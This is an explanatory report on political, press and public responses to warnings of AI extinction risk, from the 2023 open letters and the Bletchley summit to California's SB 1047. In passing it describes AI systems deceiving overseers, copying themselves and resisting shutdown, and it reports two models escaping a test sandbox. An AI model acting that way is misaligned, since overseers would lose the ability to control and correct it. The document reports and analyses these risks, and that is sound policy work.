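# How Governments, the Press and the Public Respond to Warnings of AI Extinction Risk

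## How a warning about AI becomes a political issue

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will drive humanity extinct or permanently and drastically curtail its future. For years the idea circulated mostly among AI researchers and on a few internet forums. Since 2023, some of the field's best-known scientists, along with heads and employees of AI companies, have warned the public about it. Politicians have had to respond. Some have proposed bans or treaties, some have dismissed the danger, and many have expressed alarm but done little else.

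### The claim and the numbers

Most versions of the argument are about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental tasks. The worry is that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, could build models good enough to do AI research themselves. Each generation could then help build the next, faster than people can follow, until the systems are too capable for their makers to control. A system with its own aims could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist being shut down. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) and joined its board in September 2026, wrote that without better alignment he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently, and that most people could then die.

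The word "doom" also covers a second path, in which people use AI to do the damage. AI could make it much easier to design a biological weapon or cripple a power grid.

Researchers often state their view as a p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Axios collected several of these estimates in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* in September 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has said 10% to 20%. Elon Musk has given estimates as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%.

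These figures are estimates rather than measurements, because there are no past superintelligences from which to count bad outcomes. They also measure different things. Hubinger's is the chance of extinction by a deadline, while Amodei's specifies neither extinction nor a deadline. Even the same figure is reported differently. Axios gives Hinton's 10% to 20% as the chance of human extinction, whereas Lichtenberg's Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) gives it as the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe. It therefore makes little sense to average such figures or rank people by them.

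Inside a lab, Axios explains, a 10% risk estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. People outside hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety give one-in-ten odds of disaster. They have a point, because a sincere 10%, however vague its basis, is far more risk than almost anyone accepts from a plane or a drug.

People dispute whether such warnings are sincere. Many took Hubinger's statement for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market flotation. Axios answers that prominent figures have talked this way for years. That is weak evidence of sincerity on its own, because a company can also keep up a marketing message for years. Hinton offers better evidence, because he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk.

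### The routes a warning takes

Open letters put the reputations of many signatories behind a short text. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI developers, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They wrote after an incident in which two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing. Incidents are another way a warning can become a political issue. They can seem to confirm what the letter-writers have been saying, though someone still has to explain to the public what happened and why it matters.

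People take resignations seriously because the person resigning gives something up, but the reach of these warnings varies widely. Lichtenberg reports 6.1 million views for the post in which Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and about a million for Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026. Jacob Coxon's post on leaving Anthropic in September 2026 passed 100 million views within days. All three gave broadly similar warnings, so the content alone can't explain the difference.

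Interviews and books allow a longer argument, and a book gives broadcasters a reason to invite its author. Private briefings may reach only a few lawmakers, so anyone who tracks influence by counting headlines can easily miss them. Advocates also buy advertising and test their messages. In the United States, much election money passes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Opponents of regulation use the same tools. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who advocate stronger AI policy, pointed to several super PACs set up to help elect legislators inclined not to regulate AI.

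### What news coverage does to the public

*The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) is the classic study of how news coverage relates to the issues voters consider important. During the 1968 presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly settled on a candidate. They asked each one what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, they coded the political content of the five newspapers, two magazines and two evening television broadcasts that supplied almost all of the town's campaign news. The correlation between the emphasis on each main issue in the news and the emphasis voters gave it was +.967 for major stories and +.979 for minor ones, where +1 would be a perfect match.

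Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people and politicians think are important. It affects salience, meaning how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues, but doesn't determine which side they take. McCombs and Shaw quote the earlier scholar Bernard Cohen, who thought the press often failed to tell people what to think but was "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

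Correlations that high deserve suspicion. They compare group totals across a handful of issues in one town during one month, and McCombs and Shaw conceded that such correlations don't prove the media caused anything. Voters and editors might both have been reacting to the war in Vietnam. McCombs and Shaw replied that voters see little of a national campaign except through the news. Later work gives more modest figures. McCombs reports that the vast majority of such comparisons yield correlations of +.50 or better.

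Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006), in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, suggest that media coverage has more influence on the political agenda when people cannot observe an issue for themselves. This should apply to AI extinction risk, since nobody can observe a future extinction. But they also expect dramatic, unambiguous stories with a clear remedy to have more influence than heavily hedged ones. Extinction warnings are dramatic, but they are uncertain, and experts disagree about the remedy.

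Framing means presenting an issue so that one aspect of it governs how people judge it. A reporter can present a powerful new model as a safety problem, which invites questions about testing and limits, or as part of a rivalry with China, which invites questions about how to go faster. The second approach, race framing, presents slowing AI at home as a choice that would let a rival take the lead. Frames also affect which stories politicians pick up. *One concept, many interpretations*, a research review by Sevenans, notes that politicians respond more to news that contains conflict, assigns responsibility, or fits the frame they already use.

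### From public concern to political action

Politicians are harder to influence. Walgrave and Van Aelst compared 19 studies of whether news coverage shifts politicians' attention. Nearly half found a strong effect, while others found little or none. Much of the disagreement came from what the researchers measured. Those who found strong effects had looked at symbolic agendas, such as the topics of a president's speeches. Those who looked at laws and budgets found much weaker effects.

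Congress seems to react disproportionately once press coverage of a topic crosses a threshold. *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues, 2017) matched 31,034 front-page New York Times stories with 15,435 congressional hearings held from 1996 to 2006. It defined a "media storm" as a jump of at least 150% in a topic's coverage within a week, with the topic filling at least a fifth of the front page for a week or more. Without a storm, each extra percentage point of front-page coverage went with an extra 0.26 points in the topic's share of hearings over the following months. After one storm, the figure was about 0.39.

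However, the model also includes a negative term for the media storm itself. By its coefficients, a storm leads to more hearings on balance only when the topic averages more than about 18% of the front page over three months. Few topics get that much coverage, and a hearing is only an early step toward a law.

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, offered the best-known account of the gap between noticing a problem and adopting a meaningful solution. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, describe his three "streams" as a metaphor for this gap. One stream holds problems, another holds worked-out policies, and the third holds politics, meaning who is in office and what they think they can win. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, an available proposal and favourable politics coincide. A frightening warning can supply the problem,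 but if nobody has a draft bill ready, or the people who control the timetable don't want one, the window closes before anything is passed.

The opportunity for political action closes partly because the public gets bored. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes this pattern as a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first, only experts and interest groups worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are also very confident that somebody can fix it. Next, people learn how much a fix would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem. Interest then declines, and in the last stage the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals.

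Downs thought the cycle mainly applied to problems that hurt a minority while benefiting a majority or a powerful group. Extinction risk doesn't fit this description well, because it threatens everyone and hasn't yet made anyone a victim. But AI already benefits its users and investors, so the third stage, when the public realizes that solving the problem would require sacrifices from those who benefit, should still apply.

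Downs observed that agencies and programmes founded when public attention peaks almost always persist after it fades. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on 2,071 foundings, replacements and closures of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. In the policy areas where they could compare the years before and after a peak, activity averaged 66% higher afterwards. Some of that increase may reflect the general growth of government, and replacing an agency does not necessarily strengthen it. Still, a brief panic may matter more than a long one if it produces a new office rather than just speeches.

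In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) start from the fact that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of an example. In an availability cascade, a belief comes to seem more plausible because people repeat it, whether or not it is true. Some repeat it because they know little and assume that others know more. Others go along to protect their reputations, whatever they privately think. Activists, companies or officials can deliberately try to start a cascade, and Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that such campaigns sometimes do good by drawing public attention to a neglected problem.

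Critics of AI warnings like this theory, but a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one, as Lichtenberg points out. Cascades can also spread reassurance. A hundred million views are therefore not evidence about whether AI will kill anyone, and neither is calling the reaction a cascade.

### How a US bill becomes law

Many of the proposals are American, and most American bills fail. A bill begins in the House of Representatives or the Senate and normally goes first to a committee, where the chair can let it die by never scheduling a vote. If it leaves committee, it needs a majority in the House. In the Senate, opponents can block most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate, so a contested bill usually needs support from both parties. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president can then sign or veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote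 in each chamber. A president can also issue an executive order without Congress, but it can only use powers the president already has, and a successor can revoke it. States also pass their own laws, but a federal rule can override or forbid state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Preemption of state AI laws is contentious because Congress can do it with or without setting a national standard in their place.

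### Judging a response

Responses to a warning fall into four levels:

1. Attention: news coverage, online views, searches, and the importance people give the issue in polls.
2. Official statements: speeches, hearings, and declarations that bind no one.
3. Formal proposals: bills that a legislator has introduced, draft regulations, treaty texts.
4. Binding action: laws, regulations and orders that somebody must obey.

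Responses come faster at some levels than at others. Walgrave and Van Aelst expect quick reactions to be mostly symbolic, because a substantial measure takes votes, staff and money. Two weeks after a warning, there may be many responses at the second level and none at the fourth, which is little indication of what the response will be in a year. Responses at the third level also call for some suspicion, because a legislator can introduce a bill knowing that it will never leave committee.

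It is harder to show that a warning, or coverage of it, caused a measure than to show that the measure came afterwards. Sevenans lists five conditions for a causal claim: coverage and political action must go together, the coverage must come first, no outside event may be driving both, the politicians must not have generated the coverage themselves, and there must be an explanation for their reaction. It is easy to mistake the cause with AI warnings. An escaped model could alarm reporters and senators separately, or a senator who has wanted a ban for months could hold a briefing that makes the news and then appear to be responding to the coverage.

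A warning can't have produced a bill that was proposed before it, but a bill that came later may have had other causes. A citation of the warning in an official's speech or in the text of a measure is stronger evidence, though politicians also attach old plans to whatever is in the headlines. A match between the content of the warning and the measure is harder to fake. For example, a rule that makes developers test whether they can shut a model down addresses the risk of extinction, while a rule on data-centre electricity prices does not.

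The last kind is what was already under way, and it is often decisive. Sevenans imagines a member of parliament who introduces a bill against healthcare fraud after a newspaper exposes it. The newspaper's report was a necessary condition for the bill if she learned of the fraud from it, but it only led her to act sooner if she had known for years and was already working on a remedy.

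## The open letters of 2023 and the first government responses

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Few heads of government had by then needed an opinion on whether AI could wipe out humanity. Two open letters, a magazine article and a resignation changed that over the next eleven weeks. By early November Britain had announced an institute to test AI models, the US president had ordered companies to report their largest training runs, and 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI risk. It is hard to say how much of this the warnings caused, because officials had started on some of it before the first letter appeared.

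### The call for a six-month pause

On 29 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, published an open letter to all AI labs. The signatories asked the labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs couldn't do so quickly.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) does not contain the word "extinction", though many people remember it as an extinction warning. It first asks whether machines should flood the media with propaganda and take all the jobs, and then whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Besides a pause, it calls for new AI regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated material, outside audits, liability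 for harm, and public money for safety research. Several of these proposals appeared in government plans later that year.

Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter at launch, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The count eventually reached 31,810. The British investor Ian Hogarth (2023), who signed it, wrote in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* that some of the early signatures were fake and that some researchers whose work the letter cited said they disagreed with it. The three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, were divided. Yoshua Bengio signed, Yann LeCun mocked the "doomers", and Geoffrey Hinton took a position in between. Other critics objected that such warnings distract from the harm AI already does.

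No leading lab paused as the letter requested, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The letter did, however, lead reporters to ask politicians about AI.

### Yudkowsky's article and the White House briefing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had been warning about superintelligence for some twenty years. He refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little, as he explained in TIME on the day it came out. He wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under present conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He argued that nobody knows how to make such a system care about people, and that a system that doesn't care would use the matter we are made of for something else. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but he thought the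 first serious failure here would kill everyone who could learn from it. He guessed that solving the problem could take thirty years or more, so a six-month pause would hardly help.

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with a ceiling on computing power and a record of every sale of GPUs, the chips that train AI. He said governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, even at some risk of nuclear war. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Over the next two days, he explained that he meant conventional strikes, carried out in the knowledge that a nuclear-armed country might retaliate. He didn't expect any government to adopt the plan.

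The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News raised both texts at the White House press briefing. He asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the administration would regulate AI as the letter's signatories wanted. Then he quoted the line about everyone on Earth and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" Jean-Pierre and others in the room laughed. Doocy attributed the line only to an expert from the institute, but Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* names Yudkowsky as the source.

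Jean-Pierre answered that a "comprehensive process" was under way, a phrase that appears at least five times in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). She also pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles the administration had published in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The blueprint covers safety, civil rights and civil liberties in the use of AI but does not address losing control of it.

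A claim about human extinction got from a magazine to the White House podium in one day. The attention was remarkable, but the exchange amounted to very little as a response. It is still useful evidence about the letter's influence, because if Jean-Pierre was right that a government-wide process already existed on 30 March, the letter was not solely responsible for whatever came out of that process.

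### Hinton's departure and the extinction statement

On 1 May the New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google after more than a decade there. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or further, but he no longer did. Hinton said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google, and added that the company had acted very responsibly. He was hard to dismiss because he had helped to invent the technology, had no grievance against his employer and had nothing to sell. But he was 75, so resigning was a smaller sacrifice than it would have been for a younger colleague.

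Four weeks later, on 30 May, a non-profit called the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the time of release. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the three leading labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of these three had signed the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or in person, perhaps because the pause letter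 had carried fake names.

The sentence contains no specific request, which is surely part of the reason Altman could sign it, since the pause letter had included a request that he stop work. This also made the sentence easy to quote. The two texts don't fit well with Walgrave and Van Aelst's expectation that stories with a clear remedy have more influence on politicians. The White House brushed off the letter, which proposed a remedy, while the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission both recited the sentence, which proposed none, in major speeches before the end of October. This may only mean that symbolic responses follow different rules from substantive ones, since a prime minister can agree that something should be a priority without committing to anything.

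### How Britain's taskforce turned to safety

The British government published its white paper on AI regulation on 29 March, the same day the pause letter came out. It proposed a light-touch approach with no new regulator. According to Punching Up's *The AI white paper explained* (2023), the white paper discussed risks including invasions of privacy, damage to human rights and accidents with self-driving vehicles.

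Hogarth's essay appeared in the Financial Times two weeks later. He knew the people he was writing about, having invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, and he held a small stake in Anthropic. He described asking a prominent researcher at a dinner in February how soon there could be artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task a human can. "It's possible from now onwards," the researcher replied. Hogarth wrote that he went home, thought of his four-year-old, and grew angry that a few private companies were making decisions about this technology without democratic oversight.

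Hogarth was alarmed partly because so few people worked on alignment. In 2021 he and a co-author had found fewer than 100 across the main labs, making up about 2% of the staff at DeepMind and 7% at OpenAI. He proposed what he called the Island, a sealed, high-security site where experts would do all work on "God-like AI". Any attempt to build it elsewhere would be illegal, and nobody could sell a system until it was provably safe. It is hard to know how many people read Hogarth's essay, though a forum user who reposted it had heard that it was the newspaper's most-read story for a day or so. Hogarth thought it would probably take a catastrophe to make governments take the risk seriously.

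Nine weeks later he was working for one, through a taskforce that had begun with quite different aims. Ministers had first mentioned it on 13 March, in a review of foreign and defence policy, before the pause letter came out. On 24 April they gave it £100 million. The UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* describes its job as accelerating British capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes plans for "sovereign" British models to rival ChatGPT, with uses in health care and education. The models were supposed to be safe, but the main aim was for Britain to have its own.

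On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei at Downing Street. Their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK Government, 2023), lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) cites two people with knowledge of the meeting, who said that Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

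The dates don't fit, because the Center for AI Safety published its statement six days after the meeting. Perhaps the three men had already signed and Sunak knew about it, or perhaps the sources merged two conversations. Either way, existential risk was on Sunak's agenda before the statement was public, and so was growth. Two days after the meeting, he met the head of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the UK Government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) is mostly about opportunities for industry.

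From June the government explicitly linked its response to the warnings. At London Tech Week on 12 June, Sunak said that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about its dangers, including the most extreme (UKTN, 2023). He also announced that the three labs had promised Britain "early or priority access" to their models. On 18 June the government made Hogarth chair of the taskforce, reporting directly to Sunak and the technology secretary. The taskforce still had £100 million, but its main task was now safety research in preparation for a world summit. In September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, as they told the UK Parliament.

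No official source links Hogarth's appointment to his essay. The UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* praises his annual report on the state of AI and his business record, and explains how he would sell his holdings in companies that build foundation models. But when ministers chose him, they almost certainly knew that he had just argued in a national newspaper for outlawing private work on superintelligence.

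The warnings are the best explanation for why the taskforce changed direction between April and June, though they didn't lead to its creation or funding. Nothing else in those weeks pointed so clearly towards safety, and Sunak himself cited the warnings. He also wanted Britain to become the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation, which is an industrial ambition as much as a safety policy.

### Bletchley Park and the AI Safety Institute

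In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on 26 October, Sunak (2023) drew the clearest official link anywhere that year between a warning and a government measure. He quoted the extinction statement in full. He called loss of control the least likely of the risks and told people not to lose sleep over it, but said that when so many of the biggest developers warn of such a danger, leaders have a responsibility "to take them seriously, and to act".

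He announced the world's first AI Safety Institute, which would take over from the taskforce and test new models for everything from bias to the most extreme risks. He pointed out that, until then, only the companies building AI were testing it for safety. He declined to "rush to regulate" because, he argued, nobody can write sensible laws for something they don't yet understand. By the four levels of response, the announcement was an official statement that cited the warnings and created a new public body, but it imposed no duty on any company.

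The summit followed on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that AI carries both near-term and longer-term risks, that developers of powerful systems are responsible for making them safe, and that countries should work together to address the risks. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, noted that delegates didn't try to agree on enforceable rules. Sunak announced that companies would let governments test models before release, but he didn't explain whether or how this differed from the promise he had announced in June. Bengio agreed to lead an international report on the science of AI risk.

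Getting China to attend the summit was an achievement, and Sunak had taken some criticism for inviting it. His government was ambivalent about the dangers of AI. On the eve of the summit, his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told a reception at Google DeepMind that the biggest risk was missing out on what AI could do. Protesters at the summit gates wanted the pause that the open letter had called for. Inside, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, said he opposed a pause for now but thought the industry might have to consider one within five years. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, complained that industry had captured the whole conversation.

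The summit also had a cause independent of the open letters. A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that the summit's timing and focus on safety reflected the money going into new models. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected its 2024 successors to receive 10 to 100 times that investment. Sevenans warns about this sort of outside event. Rapid progress in AI alarmed the scientists who signed the letters, and it could have alarmed ministers without the scientists' influence.

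The government had already learned how little leverage it had over the labs. According to TIME, officials asked the labs for their model weights in the weeks after Sunak's June announcement. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and officials wanted them because they allow deeper inspection than typing questions into a chat window. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. The government dropped the request, and officials privately conceded that they should never have made it. As a compromise, the labs would keep no logs of the government's tests, so that nobody could adjust a model to pass them.

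By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. Its staff checked whether the models could help someone carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and looked for signs that a model could escape its makers' control. They couldn't certify any model as safe, and they had no power to stop a release. The Labour government that replaced Sunak's in 2024 had promised binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models, but it had not yet introduced a bill in Parliament.

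### Hearings, forums and an executive order in the United States

Hogarth's essay had urged governments to hold hearings and question AI leaders. The US Senate held one on 16 May, two weeks before the extinction statement, though there is no sign that his essay prompted it. Altman told a Judiciary subcommittee that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", and he suggested a new agency to license the most capable models. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out an old line of Altman's that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind. Altman had not meant jobs, but he went along with the suggestion and discussed them in his answer.

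In September Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley published an outline for a law that would create a licensing body. Congress never passed such a law. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine closed-door forums from September to December. Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first, and one of the December sessions had "doomsday scenarios" in its title. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap in which they urged Congress to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and left committees to write any rules.

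President Joe Biden persuaded seven companies to accept voluntary safety commitments in July, then imposed binding requirements through an executive order on 30 October. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Companies had to tell the government when they were training a potentially dangerous model and share the results of their safety tests. This duty applied to any model that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological data. Biden aimed the rule at the next generation of models. GPT-4's training is usually estimated at about a fifth of the general threshold, so the rule probably covered no model then on the market.

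Several parts of the order match requests in the warnings. The pause letter's signatories wanted governments to track powerful systems and large pools of computing power, and the order made companies report both. Its definition of a dangerous model includes one that could evade human control through deception, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's worry than to anything in the 2022 blueprint. But researchers had been proposing rules based on computing power for some time, so the drafters may not have got the idea from the letter. Most of the order is about other subjects, such as discrimination, privacy, jobs and visas for AI experts, on which the administration had begun work well before March.

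Officials didn't give the letters much credit either. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who oversaw the work, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched the latest Mission: Impossible film, whose villain is a rogue AI, at Camp David and came away with plenty more to worry about. One film is weak evidence about how policy is made, but the story is a reason not to assume that a president who acts on AI has been reading open letters.

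Two days after the order, on the first day of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute in a speech in London. She also suggested that the word "existential" applied equally to present harms and to the dangers Sunak had convened the summit to discuss. She asked whether it isn't existential for an older man when a faulty algorithm throws him off his health plan.

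### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union was far ahead of both countries on law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before the pause letter. The draft banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict duties for "high-risk" uses in areas like hiring and policing. It barely covered general-purpose models. Member states added provisions on them in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, and a committee of the European Parliament voted for duties on foundation models on 11 May 2023.

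All of this came before the extinction statement. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the statement in her annual address to Parliament on 13 September, six weeks before Sunak did. She used it to argue for an international panel on AI like the one that assesses climate science, and presented the AI Act as nearly complete.

The warnings may have influenced the last round of negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The text agreed in December has a separate tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. One of the Act's recitals mentions problems of control and of alignment with human intent, which the 2021 draft did not. But the law was coming anyway, and the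 sudden success of ChatGPT would have forced legislators to deal with general-purpose models even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The warnings can credibly be said only to have helped add loss of control to the law's list of risks.

### What lasted

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. This ended the requirement to report large training runs.

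The institutes fared better, though both dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the government stressed that the institute would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth, still its chair, insisted that it had focused on security from the start, but Fortune (2025) pointed out that it had earlier invited research on such social questions. The change mattered less for extinction risk than it might seem, because the work the institute gave up was on present-day social harms. The American institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, had always been the weaker of the two, with about a tenth of the British budget.

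Downs noticed that public bodies founded at a peak of concern tend to outlast it, and these two have survived a change of government in each country. Other governments copied them, and the AI Safety Institute counted ten equivalents by its first anniversary, in November 2024. Bengio's panel published its first full report in January 2025. The summits continued in Seoul and then in Paris, where the hosts called theirs the AI Action Summit.

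The European law has been the most durable of the binding measures, and it owed the least to the letters. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute went beyond its 2023 call for a pause and asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. That statement has drawn more than 134,000 signatures, over four times as many as the 2023 letter.

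## California's SB 1047 and the dispute over who benefits from alarm

At the start of 2024, the only binding duty in the United States aimed at the most capable AI models was the reporting rule in Biden's executive order. In February Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed a much stricter law, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047). It would have legally required developers to take care that their models didn't cause a catastrophe. California's Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the state Senate passed it 30 to 9 a day later. Governor Gavin Newsom, another Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September.

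Companies, donors and politicians who had voiced concern in 2023 now had to take a position on SB 1047, a rule that would cost somebody money. Most warnings of extinction raise the suspicion that the people who spread or fund the alarm benefit from it, and these choices are useful evidence about whether they do.

### What the bill required

SB 1047 covered any model that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million of computing to train. The calculation threshold was the same as the general one in Biden's order. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) at a cost above $10 million. A start-up that spent less than these amounts on training had none of the developer's duties.

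The California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists the "critical harms" that developers had to guard against. They include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also include harm on that scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. This last category is the closest to the fear of losing control of AI. The bill excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

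The bill required developers, before training a model, to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down fully, and write a safety protocol describing their tests and the conditions for a shutdown. They had to publish the protocol with sensitive parts removed. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and they could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as a model acting without a user's request in a way that raised the risk of critical harm.

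The state attorney general could sue violators. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. A court could also award damages. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the court would consider, among other things, how the developer's protocol compared with those of its competitors.

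### Who wanted it and who didn't

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Hollywood actors' union supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, whose own AI company it would probably have covered. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading labs signed a letter in favour. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's sponsors.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement a year earlier. OpenAI argued that Congress, not a state, should set such rules. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then gave the bill qualified support, telling Governor Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator also opposed the bill, as did several prominent AI researchers, including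 Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li.

One serious objection concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The duty to shut a model down covered only copies the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to recall its models from other people's computers. But a developer would have had to take reasonable care over what modified copies might do, at least where the modification was cheap. Critics thought companies would therefore stop releasing their weights, which would hurt start-ups and universities even though the bill exempted them. That was a reasonable worry, but it is also fair to ask why a company should release a model it can't recall if it can't show that modified copies are unlikely to cause mass casualties.

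The dispute cut across party lines. Democrats wrote the bill and supplied most of the votes for it, but Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had publicly opposed it, and eight of California's Democrats in Congress had asked him to reject it. On the right, Musk supported the bill while campaigning for Donald Trump, but many of Trump's other technology backers opposed it.

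Much of the coverage simplified the story. The Los Angeles Times headline *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) sets a safety measure against an industry. This framing suited Wiener, who called the bill a "commonsense measure" that would codify commitments the large companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Opponents talked instead about innovation, small firms and open research. Both framings largely left out the engineers who wanted a law that their employers were lobbying against.

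### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a state might well have to act alone if Congress didn't. He also noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Newsom objected mainly to the bill's threshold. He argued that because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, it could give people a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

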